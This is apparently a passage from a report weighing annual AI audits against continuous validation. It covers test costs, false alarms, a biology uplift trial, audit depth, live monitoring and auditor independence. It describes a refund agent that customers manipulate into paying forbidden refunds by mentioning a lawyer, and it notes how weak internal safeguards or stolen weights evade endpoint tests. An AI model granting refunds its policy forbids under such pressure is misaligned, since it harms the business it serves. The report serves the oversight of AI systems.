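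Most published prices for continuous validation come from companies that sell it. ContextQA, which sells software testing, says that evaluating an agent costs between a few thousand and tens of thousands of dollars a year, including human review and engineering. Future AGI's *What does 100% AI evaluation actually cost?* (2026), a calculator from a seller of monitoring, estimates that scoring 100,000 interactions a day costs about $5,500 a year, or 0.015 cents per interaction. But ContextQA warns that the judge that scores an agent can cost more to run than the agent itself. The calculator also assumes that an incident in healthcare costs $7.42 million, which makes almost any monitoring look worthwhile.

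Neither seller's figure includes the time the shop's own staff would spend on alarms. If the shop tests 12 harms every month at the 5% level, it should expect about seven false alarms a year, compared with fewer than one if it tests annually. If each alarm takes two working days to investigate at $500 a day, seven would cost about $7,000. Weekly tests at the same level would cause about 31 false alarms a year and take up 62 working days. Sequential tests could reduce the number of false alarms.

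### When an earlier warning pays for itself

The yearly benefit of more frequent testing is roughly

harmful changes per year × months of exposure saved × cost of the extra harm per month.

Suppose 10,000 customers a month ask the shop for refunds that its policy forbids, and each refund paid by mistake costs $60. If the agent's failure rate rises from 1% to 5%, it pays 400 more of these refunds a month, which costs $24,000. Monthly testing detects the increase about five months sooner than annual testing, which saves about $120,000.

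The shop rarely knows how often to expect such a change. Chauvin and colleagues' log-probability study found 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint a year but did not establish how many were harmful. If one in ten caused a rise to 5%, monthly testing would save the shop about $10,000 a year on average. The extra false alarms would cost about $6,600, and maintaining the testbed all year could easily use up the rest.

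The monthly schedule would lose money if the rise were from 1% to 2%. That rise adds $6,000 a month in refunds, and on this budget monthly testing takes two months longer to detect it.

The fourth premise holds more easily for the hospital. In the earlier example, the sepsis tool began to miss six more cases a month. On average, that means 36 extra missed cases before an annual evaluation detects the change, compared with about nine under the monthly review. Few hospitals would accept 27 more missed cases to save doctors' time. But an earlier alarm would prevent much less harm if the hospital had no nurses to screen patients by hand.

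### A trial too slow to repeat every month

Some evaluations need people and laboratories for weeks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory work that someone could misuse. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks related to making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading language models. The trial had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

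Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). So few people in either group succeeded that this result can't rule out a benefit from the models. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. For an 80% chance, they would have needed roughly 630 participants, four times as many. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6.

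The participants spent about 22,600 hours in the laboratory. At an assumed $20 an hour, their pay alone would exceed $450,000. A laboratory that repeated the trial every month would have to start each one before the previous one finished.

Even an annual trial would have trouble keeping up with new model releases. Participants gained access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 during the trial, so the result reflects a changing mixture of models. The result came out in February 2026, six months after the last session.

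Benchmarks are much faster than a laboratory trial, but they don't measure how much a model helps beginners in the laboratory. Leading models had already outperformed experts on some biology benchmarks, yet they gave the beginners in this trial modest help at most. An evaluator could save money by running the benchmarks on each new model and holding another trial only after scores improve a lot. However, one trial is not enough to show how much a gain on a benchmark matters in a laboratory.

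### What only a deep audit examines

Tests through the public endpoint cannot show a company's internal practices. Brundage and colleagues point out that a developer may control its best-known product well while its staff use an internal model with broader permissions and weaker safeguards. Or it may protect its public service but store the model's weights carelessly. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without the company's filters, and a daily test of the public endpoint would still pass.

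Auditors at the second level of assurance read release checklists, decision records and past incident reports, and ask staff whether the company follows its written procedures. They also repeat some of the company's evaluations to check whether it reported only the favourable ones. In the GPT-4o case, an auditor could have seen from the release checklist that a sycophancy test was missing.

Interviews are useful but not fully reliable. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* cites evidence that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have not reported to senior management. But employees may also keep quiet because they fear retaliation, their pay depends on the company's success, or they have signed confidentiality agreements. Anonymous surveys and whistleblower protections can reduce this problem.

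An annual audit provides this depth only if its terms include it, and in 2025 developers committed to very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored their published safety policies and found almost no role for internal audit. Microsoft scored highest in that category, with 50%, and Google DeepMind scored 10%. OpenAI scored 50% for external review because it required outside checks of its security controls and safeguards, but it did not commit to an audit of whether it followed its own framework.

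### What only live use reveals

A test on either schedule contains only situations someone has thought of. Suppose the shop's conversations vary by product (10 types), language or dialect (8), payment method (5), reason for the refund (6) and state of the payment tool (4). That makes 9,600 combinations. A round of 1,000 runs covers at most about a tenth of them, and the entire annual budget covers each about once. Real customers also produce combinations that are not on the list, like the long-idle sessions in which Claude Code deleted old reasoning.

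Live monitoring can also show how customers adapt to the agent. Suppose 1% of those who ask for forbidden refunds mention a lawyer, and the agent refunds half of them, which adds 0.5 percentage points to the failure rate. If customers share this trick online and 10% mention a lawyer, it adds 5 points. The shop's stored conversations would give the same result every month, because the share of simulated customers who mention a lawyer doesn't change.

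Live monitoring detects a failure only if someone or something recognises it. In 10,000 conversations a month, a failure with a rate of 1 in 10,000 happens about once. If people check a random 500 conversations, they have a 5% chance of seeing it. An automated judge could check all 10,000, but if it wrongly flags 3% of good conversations, that one failure would be hard to find among about 300 false flags.

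Checking 500 conversations a month at five minutes each takes about 42 hours. At an assumed $40 an hour, that costs about $20,000 a year, nearly as much as the shop's 12,000 test runs would cost at the average price for agent benchmarks.

### Independence, privacy and alarm fatigue

Annual audits are often more independent than continuous validation because an outsider carries them out, but the client usually chooses and pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor may hope for more work from a satisfied client even if the fee does not depend on the result. In other industries, rules treat a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees as a threat to the firm's independence. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, Illinois will prohibit large AI developers and their auditors from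 having a financial interest in each other and will require developers to publish a summary of each audit.

Under continuous validation, the organisation usually tests its own system. Hiring an outside firm makes the testing more independent, but a contract worth several million dollars a year could make a small auditor depend on one client. Brundage and colleagues therefore want someone other than the audited company to pay for audits with continuous access.

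An outside tester could also run its own private tasks through the ordinary endpoint, if it can afford to. Hugging Face argues that universities, journalists and government safety institutes now run out of money before technical means. It proposes that evaluators publish full records of their runs so that others do not have to pay to repeat the same tests. This would make outside scrutiny cheaper, but publishing the tasks would expose them to leaks.

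Live monitoring intrudes more on privacy than an annual test. Employees and perhaps an outside company's judge read customers' messages all year, while an annual test can use invented customers. But an audit can expose other secrets. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* describes how an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a security fault during a compliance review and later used it to reach sensitive data at the bank Capital One. A company can lower this risk by recording which files reviewers open and letting them read sensitive documents only on its premises.

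Alarm fatigue is mainly a problem for continuous validation. If the shop has seven false alarms and one real one in a year, its staff may start to assume that any alarm is false. Annual evaluation causes few alarms, but staff can also stop taking it seriously. If a company's commitments are too vague to test, an audit can become a formality that the company always passes.

### Combining the two

The shop could divide its 12,000 runs between the two regimes, with 6,000 for an annual round, 3,000 for small monthly rounds, and 3,000 reserved for a full round after an update or an alarm from a cheap endpoint tracker. The reserve allows 250 runs per harm, which gives about a 98% chance of detecting a rise in that harm's rate from 1% to 5% at the 5% significance level, but only a 38% chance of detecting a rise to 2%.

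Splitting the budget makes each part of the testing less precise. A clean annual round would bound each failure rate at 0.6% instead of 0.3%, and a clean monthly round of about 21 runs per harm would bound it at about 14%. The combination is most useful if the tracker or the supplier's announcements reveal most changes. Otherwise the reserve may go unused while the small monthly rounds miss all but the largest changes.

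The table compares the regimes on this budget. Audits, live monitoring and staff time cost extra.

| | Annual | Continuous | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before an alarm | About 6 months for most changes, 8 for a doubled failure rate | Half a month for a very large increase, 10 months for a doubled rate | Days if a trigger reveals a large change, otherwise often months |
| Depth | Can include documents, interviews, security and long trials | Mostly the system's behaviour | Both, if the shop pays for an audit |
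| Breadth | Bounds each failure rate at 0.3%, but only for the planned tasks on one date | Bounds each rate at 3.6% a month, and live monitoring adds real users and unexpected situations | Bounds each rate at 0.6% once a year, with live monitoring in between |
| Independence | Usually an outsider, whom the client often chooses and pays | Usually the organisation itself | An outsider can check the organisation's own monitoring |
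| Cost | About $22,000 for average agent runs, plus an audit from about $2,000 (a seller's price for one hiring tool) to over $1 million (an estimate for a leading developer) | The same for runs, plus about $7,000 for false alarms and $20,000 for human checks of live conversations | The same for runs, plus the audit, the human checks and some false alarms |
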